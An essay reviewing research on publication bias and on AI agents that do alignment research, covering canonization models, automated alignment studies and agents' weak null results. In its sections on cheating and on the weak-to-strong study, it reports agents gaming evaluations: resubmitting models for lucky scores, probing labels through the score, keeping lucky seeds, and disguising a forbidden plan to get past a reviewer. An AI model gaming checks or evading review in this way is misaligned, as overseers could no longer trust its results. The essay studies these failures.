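*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how many negative results can go unpublished before a field starts to accept false claims. In the model, researchers repeatedly test a single claim, for example that a certain training method reduces deception. If the claim is true, each experiment supports it with probability 1 − β, the test's statistical power. If the claim is false, each experiment still supports it by chance with probability α. Researchers publish every result that supports the claim but only a share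 *r* of those that count against it.

Readers start at some level of belief, such as even odds, and update it by Bayes' rule after each publication, without allowing for unpublished results. Testing stops when they are nearly certain either way, for example 99.9% sure. Nissen and colleagues call a claim "canonized" when readers become sure enough of it to treat it as fact.

Each published success multiplies the odds on the claim by (1 − β)/α, and each published failure multiplies them by β/(1 − α). With a false positive rate (α) of 5% and power (1 − β) of 60%, a success multiplies the odds by 12 and a failure divides them by about 2.4. Out of 20 tests of a false claim, on average one will succeed by chance and 19 will fail. If researchers publish all 20, the odds fall about a millionfold. If they publish the success and only three of the failures, the odds fall slightly, and if they leave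 out one more failure, the odds roughly double, even though most of the published results are still negative.

Belief in a false claim therefore grows, on average, whenever *r* is below a break-even value. Setting the average change in the log odds to zero gives

*r** = α ln((1 − β)/α) / [(1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β)]

The table shows the value for several error rates.

| False positive rate | Power | Break-even reporting rate |
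|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 9% |
| 5% | 60% | 15% |
| 25% | 80% | 29% |
| 20% | 60% | 40% |

At the break-even rate, a false claim that starts at even odds has roughly an even chance of being accepted, so a field needs to publish negative results somewhat more often than that. Nissen and colleagues estimate that, with a 5% false positive rate and 60% power, a false claim is likely to become accepted as fact unless researchers publish negative results at least 20% as often as positive ones. With 80% power, many false claims are still accepted when the publication rate for negative results is below 20% or 30%, depending on how much certainty readers demand.

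Demanding stronger evidence doesn't help when reporting is below the threshold. Each new publication moves readers towards the false claim on average, so more publications make them more certain of it. With a false positive rate of 25% and *r* below about 0.3, stricter standards raised the chance of accepting a false claim. Running more experiments doesn't help either, because their number doesn't appear in the break-even formula. A laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments but leaves the same share of failures unreported reaches its false conclusion sooner.

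Real fields fall on both sides of the threshold. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Drug researchers published 37 of the 38 positive studies as positive, but only three of the 24 negative ones as negative, and they recast another five as positive. Negative studies were therefore reported as negative at little more than 10% of the rate at which positive studies were reported as positive. In the survey experiments that Franco and colleagues tracked, null results were reported at about 34% of the rate for strong results. In the model, that rate would be enough to meet the threshold if the false positive rate really were 5%.

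The actual false-positive rate is often higher than readers assume, because researchers try several analyses and report the one that works. If readers assume 5% but the true rate is 25%, the break-even reporting rate at 80% power rises from 9% to 59%. Nissen and colleagues found that in this case some false claims could be accepted even if researchers published every negative result. An agent that tries six independent configurations of a useless method, each with a 5% chance of a false success, has a 26% chance of at least one false success. A pipeline that reports only its best configuration can therefore mislead readers even if it also reports some failures.

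The model is simplified in ways that probably make it too pessimistic. In it, readers never suspect that results are missing, and researchers never lose interest in a claim before settling it. Real journals may also publish negative results more readily when a claim is popular, because such results are surprising. When Nissen and colleagues added this effect, false claims were accepted much less often. The SAE results may be an example, since they drew attention partly because so many people had worked on SAEs. Nissen and colleagues also limit their conclusions to small-scale facts that a field settles after one or two dozen studies. Many claims about particular alignment methods fit this description.

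### The null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, applies the same worry to AI systems that do research. These systems learn from and search a literature in which successes are over-represented, and can produce new papers faster than anyone corrects the old ones. Chauhan measures the distortion with the "null result gap":

Δ = Pr(the literature presents a hypothesis as successful | it is in the literature) − Pr(the hypothesis is true or replicates | it is in the literature)

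For psychology, Chauhan puts the first probability at 0.92 and the second at 0.36, a gap of 0.56. The gaps for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan describes all three as order-of-magnitude estimates.

The two psychology numbers appear to come from different samples. The 0.92 probably comes from a 2010 analysis, cited in *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*, in which over 92% of psychology and psychiatry papers claimed support for their hypothesis. The 36% is the share of findings that held up when researchers repeated 100 psychology experiments. A failed replication also doesn't prove the original finding false, since the repeat may have been too small or may have differed in some important way.

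A more basic problem is that Δ, the null result gap, doesn't count missing null results. Suppose researchers try 100 methods, 30 work, and they publish only those 30. Every published claim is true, so Δ is zero, yet the literature is missing 70 failures. Δ measures how far published claims can be trusted, and untrustworthy claims are only part of the harm.

Chauhan then argues that an automated pipeline widens the gap at three stages. Searches favour papers that support a hypothesis, language models turn mixed evidence into a confident story, and automated reviewers reward positive findings. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is about 2.18. Chauhan chose these assumed values as conservative roundings of effects from related research and says they are not measurements of a working AI scientist. The 1.4, for example, draws on the 40-point difference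 in publication rates that Franco and colleagues found, although Chauhan grants that a 40-point difference isn't the same as a factor of 1.4.

The paper also calculates its "amplification index" in two ways. It uses the same symbol for the product of the multipliers, 2.18, and for that product times the psychology gap, 1.22. Chauhan stresses that the index isn't a probability, which leaves it unclear what 1.22 measures. If 36% of hypotheses hold up, the gap can't exceed 0.64, even if the literature presents every hypothesis as a success. A pipeline using those hypotheses could widen a gap of 0.56 by at most 14%, but Chauhan's lowest set of multipliers implies a 33% increase. If the multipliers applied to the odds instead, 92% would become about 96%.

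Chauhan picked the three domains, none of which is AI, because their replication records are unusually well documented, and warns that the gap may be much smaller in fields where researchers more often try to disprove claims. The weak baselines in machine learning for fluid flow suggest that AI research has a gap too, but nobody can infer its size from psychology. Chauhan also argues that small biases in the same direction add up when each stage of a pipeline works on what the previous one selected, and this qualitative point applies to AI better than the size of the gap does.

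### Staff, compute and the next round of experiments

*A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* argues that an invalid finding starts to do damage when it becomes part of a field's received wisdom, because researchers then put effort and grant money into it. Its example is the widespread but mistaken belief about the role of stress in causing ulcers. Similarly, if an alignment method looked good because its failures went unreported, managers would assign people to improve it rather than work on alternatives. Losing their work on alternatives would matter because alignment experts are scarce. In a 2025 essay on whether people can safely automate alignment research, Joe Carlsmith describes alignment as a young field without many experts who can give feedback.

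Organisations also tend to give compute to methods that succeed early. Agents usually try ideas on small models first, and the organisation then decides which are worth a large run. If the record of small runs includes a method's one success but omits most of its failures, the organisation will pay for large runs it would otherwise have skipped.

Agents that read the published record repeat its omissions in their proposals. Chauhan gives a hypothetical example based on ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. A large replication across many laboratories found little support for it, but the earlier literature is full of positive studies. An agent looking for ways to improve self-control could find those studies, propose an intervention based on them and get a good score from an automated reviewer for its citations, without any part of the system making anything up.

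Language models may also be less inclined than people to propose that there is no effect. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, gave 26 language models the background and central puzzle of recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. Human authors seldom hypothesised no effect or no difference, and every model did so even less often, including those that could search the web. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from a literature with few null findings. The preprints came from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and a hypothesis of no effect isn't quite the same as a report that a method failed. Still, agents with this tendency would seldom set out to show that a popular alignment method doesn't work.

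Recording failures doesn't guarantee that agents will use them. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research agent whose instructions said that training for 100 epochs (full passes through the data) causes overfitting and should not be tested again. The agent still tested it at least six times over several runs, reasoning that the context was different. The paper attributes this to limited context windows, no lasting memory of negative results, and agents' tendency to rationalise. Complete reporting would therefore have less effect on agents' proposals than on the decisions of people who read the record carefully.

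Errors in the research record carry over into the safety assessment, where they can affect later systems. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the next system will do alignment research, its assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough. If the record doesn't show how often current agents' methods fail, this estimate would be too optimistic. Bowkis and colleagues suggest condensing a large body of research into a few new, highly informative results that humans can check, and scoring the condensed version by how well another agent can use it to predict the original research's conclusions. If the original research left out its failures, the condensed version could leave them out too and still score perfectly.

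Bao and colleagues also simulated the trade-off between speed and missing nulls. In their model, greater use of AI lets a field run more studies, but it also makes the studies' errors more alike, adds a shared bias and suppresses more null results. Net knowledge, defined as one minus the mean squared error of the field's pooled estimates, was 0.47 with null suppression and 0.76 without it. These figures depend on how strongly AI is assumed to suppress nulls, and Bao and colleagues present the simulation only as proof that such harm is possible. The simulation also gives some support to the opposing view, because extra studies helped most in young fields with little evidence, and alignment is one of those.

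### Whether the record would correct itself

Science has often recovered from mistakes like these. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium once thought to carry light. Nineteenth-century physicists accepted it without good evidence, but physicists gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Nissen and colleagues explain that even an accepted false claim can be overturned because scientific claims depend on one another. The false claim starts to conflict with others, and a result that resolves the conflict is then easy to publish. The SAE results show that alignment researchers, too, can turn against a popular method.

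Carlsmith makes a strong case for this kind of optimism. He argues that much alignment research is ordinary empirical science, in which researchers can use one experiment to test predictions from their interpretation of the last. Humanity has a good record of evaluating such work, so he expects that people can also judge it when agents do it. Automated researchers could then run many experiments on ways to check the harder, more conceptual research.

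One argument is that science corrects its errors slowly. *Time to do something about reproducibility* calls self-correction a comforting idea that can be painfully inefficient, and *Four erroneous beliefs thwarting more trustworthy research* lists "science self-corrects" as one of the four beliefs. The second paper describes a project to repeat 50 important cancer biology studies. The organisers cut the number to 18, largely because of cost but also because some of the original papers left out important methodological details. Of the first 13 replications, five gave results similar to the original. People can also act on a false claim before anyone corrects it, or even afterwards. *Is biomedical research self-correcting?* notes that millions of people took ineffective drugs for COVID-19, and that enthusiasm for ivermectin persisted after later analysis had discredited the evidence for it.

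Bowkis and colleagues answer that iteration works only if a field can survive its errors. Physicists who believed in the aether lost time, but developers who believe a flawed safety assessment may release a misaligned system before anyone finds the flaw, and could learn of it from a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think agents must do the hard-to-supervise parts of alignment research reliably the first time.

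This answer is strongest for systems too capable for anyone to test safely. It is weaker for today's systems because, as Bowkis and colleagues themselves indicate, researchers can still test alignment methods on low-risk models, and misbehaviour is often easy to catch. If agents fail to report that a training method doesn't work on a small model, someone else can find out at little risk. The dispute is therefore largely about how much of a safety assessment will rest on judgements that no safe experiment can check. Carlsmith is more optimistic, but he also regards a safety case as partly conceptual work, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

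The argument also assumes that developers will wait for slow alignment research. If they release more capable systems on schedule anyway, they may lack methods they need, and an honest record of unsolved problems won't by itself make those systems safe. Carlsmith fears this outcome if AI speeds up the development of new capabilities while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human researchers.

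## The case that faster research matters more than complete reporting

A complete record of failures is of little use if more capable systems arrive before anyone knows how to align them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives this as a reason to automate alignment research, which has to keep up because AI models already help build their successors. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three such research runs at the organisation Arcadia Impact, makes the same argument.

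Wen and colleagues add that a shortage of researchers' time limits alignment research today. They say the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so working on well-defined problems takes time from vaguer, riskier ones that need human judgement more. Agents could take over the well-defined problems, and thousands of agents could in principle do months of human research in hours.

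Unreported failures can mislead readers who judge a claim only by its published results, but a held-out benchmark gives them another way to judge it. Suppose agents try 150 training methods, 149 fail and nobody reports the failures. If someone tests the remaining method on prompts that weren't used to choose it, the result is an unbiased estimate of how well it works on prompts of that kind, however many methods the agents tried. Other agents may repeat the failed experiments, but if each takes half an hour on one GPU, the waste is small. On this view, a field that is short of time should prioritize running more experiments over keeping better records.

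This protection lasts only while the benchmark stays held out. If agents tested ten methods on it and reported only the one that passed, the missing failures would matter again. Wen and colleagues count complete logs among the benefits of automation and don't argue for leaving failures out. The claim that speed matters more is an inference from what their agents and later ones achieved.

### Ten alignment failures

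The strongest evidence comes from the automated system that Chen and colleagues describe in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which first appeared in August 2026. They chose ten faults that a deployed model might plausibly have. For each fault, they picked a small open model, of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, with plenty of room to improve. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could not train on benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

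Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method closed:

closed = (score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

If the untrained model scored 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, even though its ordinary average is 57%. A method that left even one benchmark no better than before would score zero.

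| Fault | What the benchmarks penalise | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model has shown it knows to be false | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 152 | 67% |
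| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 188 | 39% |
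| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimising, but they never saw the test examples. Each fault also had a held-out benchmark, stored under a user account that the agents couldn't read. Some of these were harder tests than others. The one for prompt injection put the model in a tool-using setting that the other benchmarks lacked, while the one for power seeking used unseen games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising. On all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark.

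Chen and colleagues then picked the leading method that did best on the held-out benchmark and tried it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where the gains persisted. They also tested it with Petri, an open-source auditing tool, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and to score the resulting conversations. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every fault. This is their cleanest test because they hadn't used Petri to choose the methods.

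The results depended on having several benchmarks. When a team of agents optimised only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there, but only 2% on a second benchmark and −12% on a third, where the model got worse. The researchers repeated this with three larger teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but on average their winning methods barely changed scores on tests the teams hadn't seen. Chen and colleagues report these null results, which limit the argument from speed, because a fast search against one narrow test can produce methods that don't work elsewhere.

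The evidence that the methods left the models' general abilities intact is weaker. The evaluator rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following fell entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to meet that standard. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check found no significant loss, but it was too imprecise to rule out one that matters. The revised paper describes the methods as "largely preserving" capability instead of "preserving" it.

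### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, and 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. The recruits spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 in total, covering seven faults. The research team implemented each idea, trained the model three times with different random seeds, and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

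The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. That average includes three faults that were easy to win because no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, not counting GPUs, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Wen and colleagues' earlier experiment cost about $22 per agent-hour with computing included, about a seventh of the human rate. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in model usage, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

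Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided. The agents could see their scores and try again, while the humans each had to submit one written idea. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might also have done better. The headline figures make the agents' lead look larger still. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%, but the agents' figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the humans' figure averages all their ideas. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, so the best human idea must have closed well over half the gap. That idea and the agents' best method used the same core technique, which trains the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as when asked plainly.

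Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. The study is better evidence for this than for replacing researchers.

The abstract also highlights a null result about human guidance. The researchers started 30 new runs from a human-written idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally. In a further test on jailbreaks, they gave five agents five different human ideas. The methods were more varied at first, but the extra variety was gone after about 20 methods. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, within the margin of error.

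All the agents had read a survey of human research before they started, so this result doesn't show that human ideas are useless. It also seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which Wen and colleagues found that agents did much better when each had a different starting direction. The guidance was different, though, because Wen and colleagues made their directions deliberately vague. In development, they found that specific ideas prepared in advance, in that case by Claude, worked much worse. Agents may benefit from starting in different directions but not from being told exactly what to try. The null result on human guidance also favours automation, so it would probably have reached the abstract under most reporting practices, and the reported failures on single benchmarks are better evidence of candour.

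### What the agents recorded

Each agent had to write a method paper giving its reasoning, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings. The system froze the paper before any score came in. This resembles preregistration, in which scientists publish their plans before they collect data.

A separate AI monitor compared the paper with the code. It rejected the method if the two differed in any important way or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the experiment. If the agent changed the code afterward, it had to apply for approval again. Every scored result, good or bad, stayed visible to the other agents on the shared forum. A team that worked without the forum closed less of the gap, though this setup was run only once.

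In this system, recording failures took almost no extra human effort, so speed and reporting conflict less than supposed. Wen and colleagues say that human researchers usually publish their final successes and leave out promising ideas that failed, whereas agents log every negative result by default. They suggest using the logs to train future agents and as a searchable archive to help others avoid repeating failures.

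A log of results can miss some failures. In the jailbreak experiment with three teams, the agents proposed 1,188 methods but trained and scored only 453, so the other 735 had no result to post. Some may have been good ideas that the agents dropped or the monitor rejected, and others may have failed before reaching the evaluator. Outsiders also benefit from a log only if someone publishes it in a form they can use. Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks, and used all 1,601 method papers to describe what the agents had tried.

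### The best of many noisy scores

How much luck inflates the best of roughly 150 scores depends on how noisy the scores are and how much the methods really differ. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the methods' true quality has standard deviation τ, and both follow a normal distribution, the best of 150 scores overstates that method's true quality by about

2.6 × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

A rough calculation shows how large this bias could be. The benchmarks have around 200 test examples each, so a model that gets 75% of them right has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the untrained model scored 50%, that error equals 6 points of the gap, and combining four such benchmarks halves it to 3. If all 150 methods were equally good (τ = 0), the winner would look about 8 points better than it really was. If their true quality varied by 9 points (τ = 9), the bias would be about 2.5 points.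 Luck can't explain an 82% gain on deception, but it could account for a noticeable part of the 26% gain on sycophancy.

Agents also exploited the noise. Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to look for cheating in all 1,601 cases and confirmed it in 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only the repeat submissions worked, and just one reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result. Repeat submissions do less damage when every score is on record, because a reader can see how many attempts it took to get the best one.

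The held-out benchmark and Petri don't have this bias when researchers use them only once, after the search. They also measure how much the extra attempts helped. For two faults, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Fault | Untrained model | Method near the middle | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
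| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in the audit result came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Going from there to the top mainly raised the benchmark score. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the audit gains stop or only shrink, because they tested just four methods per fault. If the gains stop, more attempts on the same benchmarks would mostly raise scores without improving behaviour.

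Longer runs also reached a plateau. In two further experiments, 12 agents worked for a week on all ten kinds of safety problem at once, using models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. With the larger model, the agents submitted the winning method 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it.

### Whether the gains reached production models

The earlier weak-to-strong study, which Wen and colleagues published in April 2026, had a bigger headline result and a harder time outside its own test. It asked how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

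PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the one the strong model gets when it trains on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

The 0.97 was measured on data the agents could test against as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues accept that this made their test set a validation set in practice. Some agents trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic says the researchers disqualified the hacks they found.

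Tests on new tasks gave a better idea of what the agents had discovered. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. The researchers could adjust settings for the new tasks but not change the methods.

Wen and colleagues tried one of the training ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no gain beyond the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method. The researchers' own report calls it one of the top-performing ideas and identifies it as a method that scored 0.78 in the original experiment, well below the record of 0.97. The record-setting method therefore seems never to have been tested in production. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains had vanished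 in production, which is fair for the one method the researchers tried but is little evidence about the others.

The August study includes a more encouraging attempt at a larger scale. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

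This shows that an agent's method can work on a frontier-scale model, but the 65% came from the same audit the agent was optimising for. It is also the best of more than 50 attempts, and Chen and colleagues report no held-out test for this experiment. They warn that a good score on ten chosen faults doesn't establish that a model is aligned overall.

### Failures that researchers can already measure

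Both teams limit their claims to problems with a usable score. Anthropic says that weak-to-strong supervision is unusually well suited to automation because it has a single, objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems aren't like that. Chen and colleagues dropped "Reliably" from their title in revision and added "Well-characterized", so the claim now covers only faults understood well enough to measure. They say the results may not extend to research whose outcomes are hard to check, which is where Bowkis and colleagues expect the most dangerous errors.

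For measurable faults, the hard part becomes choosing what to measure. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations. The week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model shows why the design of evaluations matters. The highest-scoring method scored 48 but made the model refuse too many harmless requests, while the best method that passed every check scored 22. The researchers had added a check for these refusals in advance. Without it, the agents would have appeared to do twice as well.

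Some faults are too new, too rare or too mild in today's models for anyone to have built a benchmark for them, so agents have nothing to optimise. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge work that is less clear-cut, which would extend automation to harder problems. That would require a method that works across many domains, and the methods tested so far have had uneven results.

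The speed may also be hard to maintain. Agents could try hundreds of methods because each test took about half an hour, but some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. As one remedy, they propose training a model to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs the experiment. That model would need examples of both failed and successful methods.

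## The case that weak null results are the greater danger

In the systems that Chen, Wen and their colleagues built, agents log their failures with almost no effort, but the log is useful only if the ideas in it really don't work. When an agent tests a good idea badly and records a failure, readers may abandon something that would have worked. This mistake is hard to correct because few people run experiments on an idea they believe has failed, whereas a false success attracts people who build on it and may notice that something is wrong. On this view, the greater danger is that agents will produce too many weak null results, meaning results from tests that had little chance of detecting a real effect.

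### Two unpublished research questions

The main evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers or have learned them in training. The researchers who wrote those papers stated the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets, and graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

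Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 in model credits, a separate GPU budget, web access and six days to work, including a 24-hour extension. It could send drafts to an AI reviewer within the system and to three outside reviewing tools. Agents in pilot runs had committed to an approach too early, so the researchers asked each agent to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough.

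One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other concerned prior-fitted networks such as TabPFN, which take a table of labelled examples as a prompt and predict the labels of new rows without further training. These models can become inaccurate without warning when the new rows differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly. It could use the model's internal activity but had no labels for the new data.

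Without help, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the one on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the one on TabPFN 1 out of 6.

Both agents began with ambitious hypotheses that the authors found reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but dropped them within hours. The agent studying personality planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. It had hoped to show that trained traits carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained, but gave that up after one early test showed no effect. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never changed direction again, and it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind requested could exist. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits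 unspent.

The tests behind these decisions were small or artificial. The TabPFN agent used real tables but created most of the data shifts itself, and used naturally shifted data only in a final set of experiments. The other agent studied five traits, apparently picked by hand. It trained on small text collections and measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the agents presented underpowered negative results as substantive findings.

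### From a few failed signals to a general claim

In the experience of Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, the internal signals that the agent tried don't work, and he thought the paper confirmed this. He also praised its honesty about its limitations. But he objected to its step from a few failed signals to the claim that no internal signal could help, which he called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

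*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, CALD, that does use the model's internals. The paper has the same four authors and subject as the one the agent shadowed, so it is probably a version of that paper. CALD needs a small set of labelled examples from familiar data. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on those examples while contradicting the model's original predictions on the new batch. If the new batch resembles the familiar data, these two objectives conflict and the error on the labelled examples stays high. If the new batch is very different, they conflict much less and the error falls. CALD raises an alarm when the error is unusually low.

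Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with two models on seven datasets where the shift clearly reduced accuracy. With the better model for each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of the shifted batches on six datasets and 71% on the seventh. None of 15 other methods was as good at detecting harmful shifts while ignoring harmless ones. But CALD gave false alarms more than 90% of the time on two datasets where the shift did little or no harm. The researchers also tuned it for this comparison using data they knew to be shifted, which a real user wouldn't have, though they report similar average detection with a fixed setting.

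CALD is still a counterexample to the agent's general claim. Anyone who relied on the agent's paper would have abandoned a direction that contained a working method. It doesn't follow that the agent should have found the method in six days, because the human researchers spent much longer and used far more computing power.

The personality study is a less direct comparison. *Persona Cartography* (2026), the human team's paper, describes small sets of added weights that strengthen or weaken each of five standard personality traits. According to the team's summary, strengthening agreeableness and conscientiousness together made a model comply less with harmful requests, with little increase in refusals of harmless ones. The agent had given up a similar claim, that trained traits affect other behaviour. But the human team used different traits and training methods, and the summary doesn't report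 a test of the agent's final conclusion, that changing weights works no better than steering activations when both have the same capacity.

The same agent also produced what amounts to a weak danger null, a failure to find a danger that researchers looked for. It trained models on harmless styles and saw no harmful behaviour. David Africa, who graded the paper, found one version of this result interesting, but largely blamed the small datasets for the failure to elicit bad behaviour, which is hard to produce anyway. The agent's own AI reviewer objected that finding no harmful action after training on a benign tone was "close to definitional". Someone reading a result like this in a safety assessment could mistake it for evidence of safety.

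### Whether settling on a negative result is reward hacking

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code for signs of reward hacking, which here would mean hiding or misrepresenting results to support a more attractive conclusion. They found no significant cases. Instead, the agents started with marketable claims and gave them up for negative ones. This surprised the team, since most collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected selective reporting.

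Some collaborators argued that settling on a negative result too early is similar to reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that requiring the agents to produce a paper, with no option to abstain, may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards a negative-results paper. An agent in that position can always write up a failure, and a weak test makes failure more likely, so it could finish its task with little effort and without lying.

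Kirgis and colleagues defined reward hacking more narrowly, as producing a paper that tricks a reviewer into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result. The agents' papers don't fit this definition, because the AI reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts and the agents openly listed their limitations. The collaborators also disagree about whether to blame a lack of creativity or a tendency to get stuck on an early conclusion.

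The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If agents write negative papers because they must hand in something, letting them report that a question is still open should reduce weak nulls. If they misjudge how much evidence they need, that option would help less, because they would still believe the question was settled. Kirgis and colleagues didn't run an experiment comparing agents with and without the option.

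### How far the pattern extends

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Members of the team note in an essay about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, which could have influenced the work. The team also reran the TabPFN question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its own software. That agent improved on the first run by using real shifted data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses. It too ran underpowered experiments and reported a negative finding.

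*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) tested whether agents can rediscover human researchers' published findings. In one task, the agent has to work out how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document sits in a long prompt. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the document is at the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the middle. Because the findings are documented, an agent that reports no effect is probably wrong. The best agent scored below 50 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of its claims were correct and how many of the known findings it recovered. Most failures came from poor planning or poor conclusions. The score counts false claims as well as missed findings, so it doesn't show how many failures were false nulls. The agents also ran on older models such as GPT-5.

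Some agents give up before they have any result. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run of about 65 seconds in which the agent stated a hypothesis and what would falsify it, then announced that it was stopping without having written any code. If a log recorded only the run's score of zero, the untested idea would look like a failed one.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, found related weaknesses in newer agents. They asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions the papers' authors had proposed. None of the 135 submissions met all the scientists' conditions. The agents often failed to abandon unproductive approaches, or narrowed the task without being asked. But over-claiming was the more common reason for failing the benchmark, so weak nulls may not be agents' most frequent fault.

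### How much a null result should change a reader's mind

The damage from a weak null depends on how much readers infer from it. Suppose a reader thinks an effect is real with probability *p* before an experiment. Let α again be the false positive rate and 1 − β the test's power. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the effect is real after a null result is

*pβ* / [*pβ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − α)]

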